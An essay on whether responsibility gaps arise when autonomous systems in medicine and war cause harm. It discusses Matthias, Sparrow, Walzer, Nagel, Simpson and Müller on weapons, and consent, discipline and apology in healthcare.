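# Responsibility in medicine and in just war when decisions are delegated to autonomous systems

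## What does it mean to be responsible for what a machine decides?

An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, selects and carries out some actions without further human decisions. Some of these systems read medical scans and make diagnoses, and others are weapons that select and attack targets. When one of them harms somebody, people look for a person who is responsible. Many ethicists think a doctor may treat a patient, and an army may fight, only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the harm that results. We will call this claim the responsibility condition. A responsibility gap occurs when it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether autonomous systems create such gaps.

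### The death of Robert Williams

Older machines rarely raised the problem, and a death in a Michigan factory shows why. In January 1979 Robert Williams, aged 25, was working at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, where a five-story storage machine moved castings on and off its shelves with one-ton carts that had mechanical arms. The machine had apparently been giving wrong counts of its stock, so someone asked Williams to climb into the racks and fetch parts by hand. An arm hit him in the head and killed him, according to the Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983). The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* recounts his family's claim that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. In August 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million against a division of Litton, the company that had built the machine.

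The jury found Litton liable for negligence and for breach of an implied warranty, an unwritten promise that a product is fit for its use. Litton settled for less than the verdict without admitting liability, then tried to recover the money from Ford. It argued that Ford had skipped the training Litton offered and had let Williams into the racks with the machine's lockout switched off. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected Litton's claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) because the family had sued Litton for its own fault and Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such a loss. The Michigan Court of Appeals had explained in a footnote to its own decision, *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), that makers must not put defective products on the market and that employers must supervise and instruct the people who work with dangerous machines.

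The lawsuits therefore depended on which company had failed to do its part. *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias, describes the general rule behind such disputes. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works the way its maker specified. If it departs from the specification, the maker is responsible. The operating manual transfers control by telling the operator what the machine will do, and an operator who then switches it on accepts responsibility for the result. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is solely to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault.

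Under the rule, sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole and is lost. Nobody is responsible for the loss, and society bears the cost. The lack of a responsible person is therefore not new or alarming in itself.

### Four senses of responsibility

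The Michigan verdict determined who had to pay, but not whether any engineer at Litton or supervisor at Ford deserved blame. The word "responsible" covers both questions. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing four senses of the word.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabeled the vial is a cause of the patient's death. A gunner who fires on coordinates garbled by a radio fault is a cause of the resulting deaths. Neither has necessarily done anything wrong. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome, so one death usually has many causes, and a machine or a storm can be among them.

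Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. A hospital pharmacist has to check the drugs sent to the wards, and a battery commander has to verify a target before ordering fire. These duties exist before anything goes wrong, and a person who neglects one for years may, by luck, hurt nobody.

Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame, praise or a demand for reasons. It combines answerability and accountability. A person is answerable when others can fairly demand their reasons. Kiener stresses in *AI and Responsibility* that these are justifying reasons, the good that the person saw in acting, which no eyewitness could supply. A surgeon whose patient dies in a well-run operation owes the family her reasons for operating. An officer who ordered a lawful strike, expecting it to kill some bystanders, owes his reasons for thinking the target worth those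 deaths. A person is accountable when they can fairly be blamed or sanctioned, which normally requires a fault, such as the surgeon having been drinking or the officer never having asked who else was in the building.

Philosophers disagree about how far answerability extends. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who is driving carefully when, by bad luck, he runs over a child. Kiener holds that the driver must still answer to the parents, because he caused a kind of harm that every driver has a duty to guard against. David Shoemaker ties answerability to a person's judgment, and holds that the driver is not answerable because the accident reflects nothing about his judgment. If Kiener is right, several people can easily be answerable for a harm that no one is to blame for.

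Legal liability, the last of Hart's senses here, means being legally required to pay compensation or being subject to punishment. It often coincides with moral fault, as when a soldier who shoots a prisoner faces trial. But the law can also impose liability without fault. A hospital may have to pay for a mistake by a nurse it employs even if its managers did everything properly.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, explains that the dispute over autonomous systems is about moral responsibility, meaning whether anyone is a proper candidate for blame. Nobody doubts that people help to cause what these systems do, or that designers and users have duties. The chapter also sets aside cases in which a culprit exists but is hard to find. An owner who runs a software agent from behind a string of shell companies, a worry raised in *A Pragmatic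 View of AI Personhood* (2025), may be hard to find but is still responsible for it.

Cases with many contributors are harder to classify. Nearly 200 people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ferry was poorly designed. The handbook chapter says that several people were responsible, but that their shares are difficult to work out. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the philosophical literature, lists the same case as a possible gap, because the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. The overview uses "gap" for any case where people can properly bear less responsibility than the harm seems to demand, while the chapter uses it only where nobody is responsible at all. Matthias argues for a gap in the chapter's stricter sense.

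### Control and knowledge

Most theories of moral responsibility require that a responsible person could influence what happened (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, what was at stake (the knowledge condition). *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) adds that ignorance or loss of control excuses a person only if it is not their own fault. A doctor who never read the warning on a drug is not excused by her ignorance of the danger, nor is a pilot who flies drunk excused by losing control of the helicopter.

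The provisos require us to look at an earlier moment, and much depends on how far back we may look. In the handbook chapter's example, a driver who knows he has epilepsy sets out anyway, has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. He had no control when the car hit her, but the chapter argues that he is responsible because he understood the risk and chose to drive. It concludes that responsibility never required control over events already under way. Lang and colleagues' wording also makes the driver responsible, because his loss of control was culpable, but it keeps control as a condition. On either view, a commander who releases an autonomous weapon, knowing that such weapons sometimes kill civilians, begins to resemble the driver.

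A person who knows a risk and goes ahead is answerable for the outcome, but is to blame only if the risk was not worth taking or nobody took care to reduce it. When a patient accepts a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying in surgery and does die, few people would blame the surgeon, even though she also knew the risk.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias thinks the arrangement that worked for storage robots and candles fails for learning machines. His argument runs as follows.

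1. Nobody can fully predict or control a machine that learns and changes its own behavior while it works.
2. A person is morally responsible for what a machine does only if that person can sufficiently predict and control it.
3. So some of the harms that such machines do have no responsible human.

The argument also takes for granted that the machine cannot be responsible in the person's place.

Matthias supports the first premise with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect each line, and any error is the programmer's own. The makers of early medical expert systems could not always follow how the systems searched for conclusions, but the rules were stored as readable symbols that someone could correct. A neural network instead stores what it has learned in the strengths of its internal connections, and people can find out what it has learned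 only by testing it. It is therefore a black box, meaning that its users, and often its makers, cannot explain how it gets from input to output. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, reduces the makers' control further when the trials take place while the system is in use. Matthias's example is a bank of sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor tower that keeps adapting to the traffic. Such a system has to make mistakes in order to learn, so its makers cannot remove the errors in advance and have to permit them.

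Matthias's article already includes a medical example, a program that learns to recognize lung cancer cells in microscope images, meant for regions with no experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to miss very few cancers, which meant accepting more false alarms, and a false alarm can do a patient serious financial, practical and emotional harm. Matthias sees no one to hold responsible for that harm, because the programmers made the safer choice and there is no human expert on site to check each result. The point about checking is sound for a remote clinic but does not apply to decision support, which is software that recommends a diagnosis, treatment or target and leaves the formal decision to a person. Matthias mentions weapons only in passing, in a list that includes missile targeting systems. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the military case three years later.

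The argument shifts from "fully" to "sufficiently" between its premises. People are often responsible for what a dog, a junior doctor or an infantry platoon does, though nobody fully controls any of them. The argument works only if control over learning machines falls below the level responsibility requires, and Matthias does not say what that level is. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) has the same problem when it applies the argument to AI agents on the ground that users, developers and deployers all lack "complete control" over them. This is true, but on its own it does little to show that they have too little control to be responsible.

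Matthias considers one way to close this gap. The elevators' makers might know that 97 percent of them run within one percent of their best performance. In a footnote, he dismisses such figures on the grounds that they don't guarantee against errors and so don't help with responsibility. That is too quick, at least for medicine, where doctors routinely choose drugs and operations based on error rates and answer for the choice.

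### Where the critics object

Critics usually deny the second premise. The handbook chapter argues that users can be responsible without controlling the machine at the moment of harm, provided they knew what kinds of harm it might do and used it anyway. It concedes that a gap may remain where the harm was unforeseeable. Other critics accept the second premise but argue that developers, commanders or users do have enough control once the case is properly described. If so, the machine's unpredictability never mattered as much as Matthias supposed. Still others grant that nobody is responsible but deny that anyone needed to be. They consider a misdiagnosis by a well-tested system an accident, like the loss of the vehicle on Mars, and think it is a mistake to look for someone to blame.

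Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace part of this disagreement to a question that the philosopher Peter Strawson raised in 1962. On one view, responsibility is a fact about a person's capacities and situation, and blame is right or wrong depending on whether it fits that fact. On the Strawsonian view, the practice of holding one another responsible comes first, and to be responsible is to be an appropriate target of that practice. Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors and found none who combined the Strawsonian view with belief in a responsibility gap. This makes sense, because if the practice comes first, people can keep demanding reasons and apologies from hospitals and armies, and the practice can change as the machines do. Anyone who starts instead from control and knowledge has to accept that there may be nobody to blame, however strongly people want to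 blame someone.

### The claim about medicine and war

Both fields have settled standards of conduct. In medicine, the usual test of negligence is the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the circumstances. In war, the corresponding rules belong to *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs how people fight. The principle of discrimination allows attacks only on legitimate targets, and proportionality forbids excessive harm to civilians. These standards help determine what a doctor or an officer should have known and done, but they do not prohibit treatment or fighting when no one can bear responsibility for the outcome.

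That further claim is the responsibility condition, and its supporters apply it to both medicine and war. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, an article on how people might hold machines themselves responsible, Tigard (2021) writes that the ability to locate moral responsibility "is often thought to be a necessary condition" for permissible medical practice and for "engaging in a just war". This belief needs an argument, because people tolerate plenty of harm for which no one is responsible, from storms to the rare side effects of good drugs. The same argument may not work for both fields, since patients can usually agree to the risks of a treatment, but civilians near a target have not agreed to the risks of an attack.

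## Why must someone be responsible for deaths in a just war?

According to Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), "a fundamental condition of fighting a just war" is that someone can bear responsibility for the enemies killed in it, especially the civilians. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons if nobody can fairly bear responsibility for what the weapons do. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) still lists accountability gaps among the main issues these weapons raise. Sparrow's footnotes cite two older works, by Michael Walzer and Thomas Nagel, which both discuss the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, but neither contains quite the condition that Sparrow defends.

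### Walzer on soldiers and their officers

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) treats the assignment of responsibility as the critical test of any argument about justice in war. He argues that soldiers and statesmen act freely more often than they admit, and that some of their choices are moral ones, so it must be possible to praise or blame them. If there are war crimes, there must be criminals. He concludes that there can be no justice in war without "responsible men and women".

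This sounds like the responsibility condition, but a few lines earlier Walzer denies that we can name a guilty person for every violation of human rights in wartime. Fear, coercion, ignorance and even madness excuse some of the people who commit them. A theory of justice should direct us to the officeholders who owe an accounting, such as the head of a government or the commander of a campaign, and help us judge their excuses. Walzer's condition therefore applies to war as a practice. Some wrongful deaths can be nobody's fault without making the whole war unjust.

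Walzer insists that soldiers are not instruments. At My Lai, American troops killed between four and five hundred villagers on the orders of a lieutenant. A few refused to fire, one shot himself in the foot to get away, and a junior officer stood between the villagers and his fellow Americans. Their refusals are evidence that the others could have refused too.

When the killers do have an excuse, Walzer holds their superiors responsible. He retells a Dutch story about a German soldier who stepped out of a firing squad rather than shoot hostages. His comrades then executed him with the hostages. Walzer thinks the comrades committed murder but were not responsible for it, because they faced immediate death if they refused. He holds responsible the officer in charge and the superiors who had decided to kill hostages. An autonomous weapon resembles a squad whose members can never be guilty, so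 someone is responsible for the deaths it causes only if responsibility passes up to the people who sent it.

Sparrow does not draw on these chapters. He cites Walzer only on human rights and civilian immunity, and takes his main idea about respect from Nagel.

### Nagel on hostility between persons

In *War and Massacre*, Nagel (1972) asks why some acts of war are wrong however much good they would do. He answers that hostility is a relation between persons and has to suit its target. Whatever justifies attacking someone must be a fact about that person. A soldier who machine-guns a man throwing grenades at him is responding to what the man is doing. If he instead shoots the man's wife and children to distract him, he attacks people who pose no threat.

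Nagel holds that whatever we do to people intentionally, we must aim at them as subjects, who could recognize the attitude behind it and see themselves as its object. One rough test is whether the attacker could justify the act to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet can say "It's either you or me," but nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender. Nagel calls an attack that fails the test "a purely bureaucratic operation".

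Sparrow takes from Nagel the premise that a killer needs a reason that he could address to the person killed. Sparrow has to add that when a machine picks the target, nobody has such a reason. Nagel assumes an attacker who has reasons and asks whether they are of the right kind. He never claims that somebody must be responsible for each death. His absolute prohibitions also cover only what people do to others deliberately, so they don't cover civilians who die as a side effect when bombers attack a munitions plant, though such deaths may be wrong on other grounds.

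Nagel was wary of using his principle to condemn a technology as such. In a footnote he considers whether modern war has become too impersonal and too large in scale to be an acceptable form of hostility, in which case his view would amount to pacifism. He sets the idea aside and says he doubts its assumption that "a technology dictates its own use".

### Sparrow's three arguments

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. It has reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes. Sparrow argues that the programmers could not predict the choice, the commander did not control it, and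 the machine cannot suffer punishment, so none of them can fairly bear responsibility. He gives three arguments for why this matters.

His first argument is that respect for our enemies requires at least that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill them. Otherwise we treat them "like vermin". Their grieving relatives are also entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were.

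The argument from respect should cover every death in war, because an enemy soldier whom an army kills lawfully is as much a person as one it murders. But an officer who ambushes an enemy column within the laws of war has done nothing blameworthy and can only give her reasons. A condition that covers every death can therefore require only answerability. Requiring someone to blame would limit the condition to wrongful deaths. Sparrow switches between these two versions of the condition. In one passage he wants someone to be responsible for "each death caused in war", and later he writes of enemies who are "killed unjustly".

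The broad version is easier to satisfy than it looks. An officer who releases an autonomous weapon can explain why she sent it, to what area and against which enemy, though not why it attacked one tank crew rather than the one behind it. A gunner firing at a distant position also cannot explain why a shell killed one man and missed another, and few people think this makes artillery disrespectful. The surrendering column is a harder case because the officer's reasons for launching the aircraft do not explain why it bombed men who had surrendered, and the relatives would be right to find her answer inadequate.

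Sparrow's second argument is that the principle of discrimination presupposes people who are responsible for attacks. An avalanche that buries a village does not violate the principle, because no one is responsible for it. He suggests that responsibility may be a precondition for applying the rules of war (*jus in bello*) at all, and not just one of their requirements.

Taken literally, this would put the weapon outside the rules, along with the avalanche, without showing that anyone had broken them. To justify a prohibition, Sparrow also needs the claim that people must not start killings that no rule governs. That claim is plausible, but the rules do govern the officer who starts the killings. Walzer's discussion of General Omar Bradley shows how the rules can apply to someone who picks none of the victims. In July 1944 Bradley planned to bomb about five square miles outside the French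 town of Saint-Lô to open a way through the German lines. He decided not to warn the inhabitants because that would also have alerted the Germans. Walzer holds that Bradley still had to consider whether a less populated sector, lower-flying planes or more precise artillery would have spared some of them, even at greater risk to his own troops.

So this argument requires only role responsibility, meaning that for each attack, lawful or not, someone must have duties regarding it. It does not show that someone must be to blame afterward, because a commander can do everything the rules require and civilians may still die.

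The third argument is about consequences. If nobody can identify those responsible for war crimes, Sparrow writes, there will be no one to prosecute, and armies will fight much worse wars. This argument does require people who can be punished, but only for wrongful deaths, and only for enough of those deaths to keep everyone else careful, since deterrence doesn't depend on catching every culprit.

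This argument may also be too weak. If only deterrence matters, a state could announce that it will punish the commander for anything the weapon does. Walzer examines a similar case. An American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control troops who had murdered civilians and prisoners in the Philippines. No evidence showed that he had ordered the killings or known about them, and the American invasion had wrecked the communications he needed to stop them. The usual defense of such verdicts is that automatic punishment makes commanders try as hard as they can. Walzer replies that people's best efforts sometimes fail, and that punishing a man regardless uses him as an example, which nobody has a right to do. Sparrow would agree, since he thinks it unjust to punish an officer for what she could not control. But then the case against the weapon depends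 largely on fairness to the officer, and the argument from consequences cannot rule out the weapon alone.

### Accidents, landmines and nuclear weapons

Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, "and even more so in war", and that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for them. He regards these cases as regrettable failures to live up to the principles of justice, but doesn't think they make it wrong to fight. An army must give up a weapon only if the weapon's nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold individuals responsible for the casualties it causes. The condition therefore applies to kinds of weapons rather than to each death. Rifles meet it even though some bullets ricochet and kill people by bad luck. Sparrow doesn't specify how often responsibility must be impossible to assign before a weapon fails the condition.

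Sparrow thinks that anti-personnel landmines and weapons of mass destruction already fail the requirement that someone be responsible for deaths in war. People usually object to these weapons because they do not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Sparrow suggests that the same fault can be described as nobody taking responsibility for the decision about who dies. Whether a mine kills a soldier or a farmer depends on who steps on it, and the army that laid it has shown that it does not care which.

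The comparison does not quite support his test. In a footnote, Sparrow grants that people readily hold whoever used a weapon of mass destruction responsible for all the deaths, because the user could expect civilians to die and there is no one else to plausibly hold responsible. Responsibility for a nuclear attack is therefore easy to assign. The real objection to such an attack is that nobody chose the individual victims for a reason, and a person can be entirely to blame for that. For example, a general who scatters mines around a village is guilty because he left the choice of victims to chance.

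Sparrow adds that both reasons for blaming the user may fail with an autonomous weapon. The commander may have had no reason to expect the deaths, and the machine may seem to be another agent responsible for them. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) rejects this, arguing that the commander chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that a system acting alone might make errors. This is convincing for a weapon known to mistake some trucks for tanks, but less so for the aircraft that decides to bomb prisoners, because a commander can expect occasional mistakes without foreseeing a massacre.

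### Simpson and Müller on fair risk

Other philosophers deny that we should start by looking for a responsible person. Some defenders of autonomous weapons, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, argue that the weapons are justified if they cause fewer deaths than human soldiers do. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses the similar claim that robots might reduce war crimes alongside Sparrow's responsibility gap. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) seek a defense that someone who distrusts comparisons of death tolls could accept. They assume, as Sparrow does, that a benefit to many people does not by itself justify victimizing one.

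Simpson and Müller begin with bridges. They use the term "tolerance level" for the standard of reliability to which engineers must build a bridge. The standard depends on what the bridge is worth, what greater safety would cost, and who would suffer if it fell. If an engineer puts too much sand in the concrete, or a driver takes a seven-ton truck over a bridge marked for five, that person is responsible for the collapse. But if the bridge falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, and the money needed to make it survive such a flood was better spent elsewhere, the deaths are no one's fault.

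Only statistics can show whether a drug meets the standard. Suppose the standard allows an anti-malarial drug to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in a thousand. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug exceeds that rate. The company knows its product sometimes harms people, so Simpson and Müller hold it responsible for the harm and accept that it may owe compensation. The company is not to blame if selling the drug was justified.

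Simpson and Müller apply the same scheme to weapons. Governments must set a standard for how reliably an autonomous weapon attacks only combatants, engineers must meet it, and commanders must keep to the conditions the weapon was designed for. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the resulting deaths. If they all do their part, the weapon may still kill, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, and nobody will be to blame for those civilian deaths. Simpson and Müller openly accept this gap. Each civilian killed had a right not to be attacked, and the weapon infringed it, but in their terms an infringement is a violation only if someone ought to have acted otherwise.

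An obvious objection is that the standard for killing civilians should be perfection. Drivers who cross a bridge benefit from it and accept the risk, but civilians in the enemy country never agreed to face autonomous weapons, which make the other side's soldiers safer. Simpson and Müller compare this to a world in which only Toads own cars and the Moles and Badgers have to walk. To explain what would be unfair, they borrow a principle from the philosopher James Lenman. People who impose a risk must take reasonable precautions for the safety of each person affected, and must be able to justify what they do by reasons that each of those people has. In the examples below, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death if nobody acts. The first two examples come from Lenman.

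| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe for the sake of the rest. The objector thinks autonomous weapons do the same to enemy civilians. Simpson and Müller answer that this starts from the wrong baseline, because without the weapons the civilians would face human soldiers, who also kill civilians. If the weapons kill fewer civilians, the case resembles policy G, because the civilians gain too, though less than the soldiers who no longer have to fight. They compare the weapons to a dam above a valley that often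 floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger to the villagers, but they are less likely to drown than before.

Policy H would be fairer than G, but nothing like it is available, because autonomous weapons unavoidably take one side's soldiers out of danger. Rejecting G on grounds of equality would leave everybody at greater risk. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that this risk be as low as technology can make it. They regard these conditions as necessary but not sufficient, since weapons that spare a country's own troops might, for instance, make it too willing to go to war.

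That last worry is more damaging than they allow, because it changes what the weapons should be compared with. Rain will flood the valley whether or not anyone builds a dam, but a government decides whether to fight. If it would have stayed at peace without autonomous weapons, the civilians' alternative was peace, and the weapons have made them less safe.

### A weapon that kills fewer civilians

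Suppose, then, that a country with a just cause will fight in any case. It has to drive an enemy force out of a region where 100,000 civilians live. With human troops, it would kill 1,000 enemy soldiers and wrongly kill 40 civilians. Twelve of those 40 deaths would be someone's fault, through cruelty or carelessness, and the other 28 would be honest mistakes. With autonomous weapons, it would kill the same 1,000 soldiers and 10 civilians. All 10 civilian deaths would result from errors that occurred at the rate testing had predicted, and nobody would be to blame. No one can yet build a more accurate weapon.

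Each civilian's risk of death falls from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 10,000, so the weapons are permissible under Simpson and Müller's two conditions. The number of civilians who die with nobody to blame also falls, from 28 to 10, although their share of the wrongful deaths rises from 70 percent to 100 percent. It is hard to see why anyone should prefer a war with 30 more civilian deaths to keep that share down.

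Whether the weapons pass Sparrow's own test depends on which casualties count. If all casualties count and the commander is responsible for the 1,000 soldiers she sent the weapons to kill, someone is responsible for 99 percent of the casualties, and the weapons pass. If only wrongful deaths count and someone must be to blame for each, the weapons fail, but so do the human troops, because no one is to blame in 28 of 40 cases. The weapons fail while the troops pass only if the commander is not responsible even for the enemy soldiers she meant to kill, or if someone is responsible for a soldier's honest mistake but no one is responsible for a weapon's error.

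Sparrow can reply that his argument is about machines that act on ends of their own, not these weapons. He grants that a merely unpredictable weapon may be like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire accepts that some shells will go astray. Simpson and Müller also place their gap at a lower level of autonomy than his, among machines whose ends the programmers have fixed. The two sides might then agree about these machines and disagree only about more independent ones. For those, Simpson and Müller deny that any gap exists, since a warlord who arms children is responsible for the people they kill. But if Sparrow makes this reply, his condition no longer excludes a large class of autonomous weapons.

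A second reply is that the figure of 10 would not last. If no one is ever held responsible for a wrongful death, armies may stop testing the weapons properly, or send them into towns they were not built for. This is a serious practical worry, but blaming careless engineers and commanders would address most of it, without having to blame anyone for the errors that remain when everyone has been careful.

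Sparrow's later article, *Robots and respect* (2016), adds a third reply, objecting to judging the weapons by what human soldiers usually do. An army that carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three. We can reasonably expect perfect compliance from soldiers, even though they seldom achieve it, because they are free to hold their fire. An army that sends a machine certain to make errors has given up on compliance in advance. Sparrow is also unpersuaded by the argument that civilians would prefer the machines, because the same army makes both of the threats they are choosing between.

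The point about carelessness is right, but it applies to the 12 deaths that were the human troops' fault, which the weapons would prevent. The remaining errors are more like the 28 honest mistakes, which nobody could have avoided by trying harder. The civilians' preference does not amount to consent, but it gives the army a reason for using the weapons that it could offer to each civilian, which is close to what Nagel asked for.

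### Sparrow's later argument from respect

By 2016 Sparrow himself had become less confident in the responsibility gap argument. He writes that it probably depends on a richer notion of autonomy than the one he now uses, and that some weapons under development seem likely to have no agency at all. He also grants that autonomous weapons might reliably distinguish military targets in some settings with few civilians, such as air or underwater combat, though he doubts that they could recognize when an enemy has surrendered. He still wants to ban them, and he looks for a justification in Nagel's idea that we must treat our enemies as persons even in war.

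The strongest form of the argument is that when a machine decides to attack, no human decides whether the target should live or die, so the relation between persons that Nagel requires is missing. Sparrow recognizes that this works only if the machine does the killing. If the machine is a tool, the officer who launches it is the killer, and she can stand in the required relation to her victims without knowing who they are, just as an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometers away can.

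He therefore turns to what choosing such a tool expresses. Convention partly determines what counts as respectful treatment. Mutilating a dead soldier is a war crime because it shows contempt, even though it causes no suffering, and societies differ over which treatment of a corpse shows contempt. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots authorized to kill, and takes it as evidence that most people see sending one as a profound insult to the value of human life. If they do, using these weapons is disrespectful under current conventions, even if they kill with the same missile a human pilot would have fired. He thinks this is enough to justify a treaty against them, but concedes that the case is weaker than many critics would like.

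A survey can find hostility to autonomous weapons without revealing the reason for it. People may expect the weapons to malfunction, which better engineering could address, or they may fear becoming targets themselves. Simpson and Müller add that conventions change. They expect the horror to fade as robots become ordinary, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines, and note that hardly anyone now thinks artillery less honorable than killing face to face. Sparrow can accept that the convention may change and still insist that armies respect it while it lasts, as they must respect conventions on the treatment of the dead. His later argument would apply even if a commander accepted full responsibility for every death, because the insult would lie in the means she chose. It therefore gives a reason to ban the weapons but does not support the responsibility condition.

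## Why must someone be responsible for a patient's treatment?

Sparrow argued at length for the responsibility condition in war, but writers on medical AI more often take it for granted. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 review of AI in gastroenterology, describes the usual assumption that clinical decisions come from identifiable professionals who can explain, justify and accept responsibility for them. To judge the condition, we have to work out from ordinary medical practice why a patient would need such a person. The reasons may differ from those in war, because a doctor is supposed to be on the side of the person she might harm.

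### Consent and the duty of care

Cutting open a patient's abdomen would be a serious assault if a stranger did it. A surgeon may do it because the patient has consented, and that consent counts only if somebody has told him what the operation involves, what might go wrong and what the alternatives are. He also agrees to treatment by someone with a duty of care, an obligation to look after his interests with reasonable skill. Giubilini (2025) points out in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* that people accept duties of this kind when they enter the profession, and that outsiders don't have them.

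Giubilini also discusses a proposal to replace the word "trust" with "reliance" when describing medical AI. We rely on a thermometer because it behaves predictably. Trusting a doctor also means expecting some goodwill from her. A patient's trust would be misplaced if nobody had taken on his care, no matter how accurate the machine treating him was.

Black-box software can also interfere with informed consent. Lang and colleagues cite Ryan Felder's argument that informed consent may include a right to hear, on request, how the clinical team reached its diagnosis. A doctor who doesn't know how the software reached the diagnosis can't give the patient that explanation.

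All this requires someone who has duties to the patient and can answer questions before treatment starts. It does not require someone to blame if the treatment fails, and it may not require a doctor. Suppose a clinic sells a cheap skin check by machine and tells customers how often the machine is wrong and that no doctor will look at the result. An adult who could have seen a dermatologist but chooses the machine has given valid consent, much like someone who buys a home pregnancy test. The argument for making someone responsible is stronger for patients who have no real alternative, and strongest for an unconscious patient in an emergency room, who can't consent and depends entirely on somebody's duty to act in his interest.

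### Licenses and discipline

Regulators license doctors as individuals, and they can suspend or strike off only a named person. Giubilini gives the example of a doctor who misses an early skin cancer, which then becomes untreatable. Whether or not she was negligent, she has to explain herself, because preventing harm to patients is one of the obligations that define her relationship with them. The patient, the doctor's professional body or a court then judges her explanation, and she is cleared if it is good.

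Discipline depends more on a doctor's fitness to practice than on how much harm she has caused. A surgeon who operates drunk can lose her license even if all her patients recover, and a careful surgeon keeps hers after a patient dies. Medical discipline therefore needs named people who hold duties, but it doesn't need a culprit for every injury. Drugs can't be disciplined, but regulators approve them and hold their manufacturers to conditions. Regulators could treat diagnostic software the same way.

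### What doctors owe a patient they have harmed

Medical care often harms patients. *No Blame No Gain?* (Parker and Davies, 2020) cites a review which found that just under 10 percent of hospital admissions involved an injury or complication caused by the care rather than the disease, and that almost half of these were avoidable. Britain's General Medical Council, which registers doctors, instructs them to tell patients when something has gone wrong, apologize, and explain the likely effects.

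*The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals*, a 2020 review of research on disclosing errors to patients, found that most professionals regarded disclosure as a moral and professional duty and saw accepting responsibility as an important part of it. But they often attributed errors to the system, and professionals in only one of the studies mentioned the importance of an apology.

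Tigard thinks that blaming the system can make things worse, because a grieving family may feel that everyone is pushing responsibility onto an abstraction. His article *Taking the blame* (2019) opposes modern healthcare's move away from blaming individuals. He argues that guilt, regret and remorse help clinicians disclose their errors, and that those who take the blame are best placed to apologize and show that they take the mistake seriously.

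Duthie, Fischer and Frankel (2019), in *Blame and its consequences for healthcare professionals*, agreed about the apology but replied that telling clinicians to take the blame contradicts the research and could do more harm than good. In *Taking one for the team* (2019), Tigard responded that they had misunderstood what he was demanding and from whom. He set out the demand more fully in a blog post, *But it's not my fault* (2019), where he argued that someone connected with the harm should apologize or express regret, even if that person was not at fault. He thought this should often be someone other than the clinician who made the mistake, because that clinician has probably suffered enough self-blame already, and that staff with burnout should not take on any more blame. Tigard expects the question to come up more often as new medical technologies cause harms whose source is unclear.

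Tigard's view allows an apology even for a death that nobody could have prevented. A ward manager can tell a family that she is sorry their mother died, that she speaks for the hospital and that she will find out what happened, but she can't honestly say that the death was her fault. If this apology gives the family what the hospital owes them, Tigard's proposal calls for someone answerable, and "taking the blame" is a misleading name for it. The proposal also counts against a strict responsibility condition, because if an innocent person can make the apology, the family had no claim to a culprit.

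### Blame and learning from mistakes

In 2012 a New York hospital wrongly discharged a 12-year-old boy, who died of sepsis shortly afterward. The hospital then introduced a new discharge policy with additional checklists. Lang and colleagues think the hospital owed this change to the boy and his family as well as to future patients. To make such a change, a hospital needs people who can find out what went wrong and have the authority to correct it.

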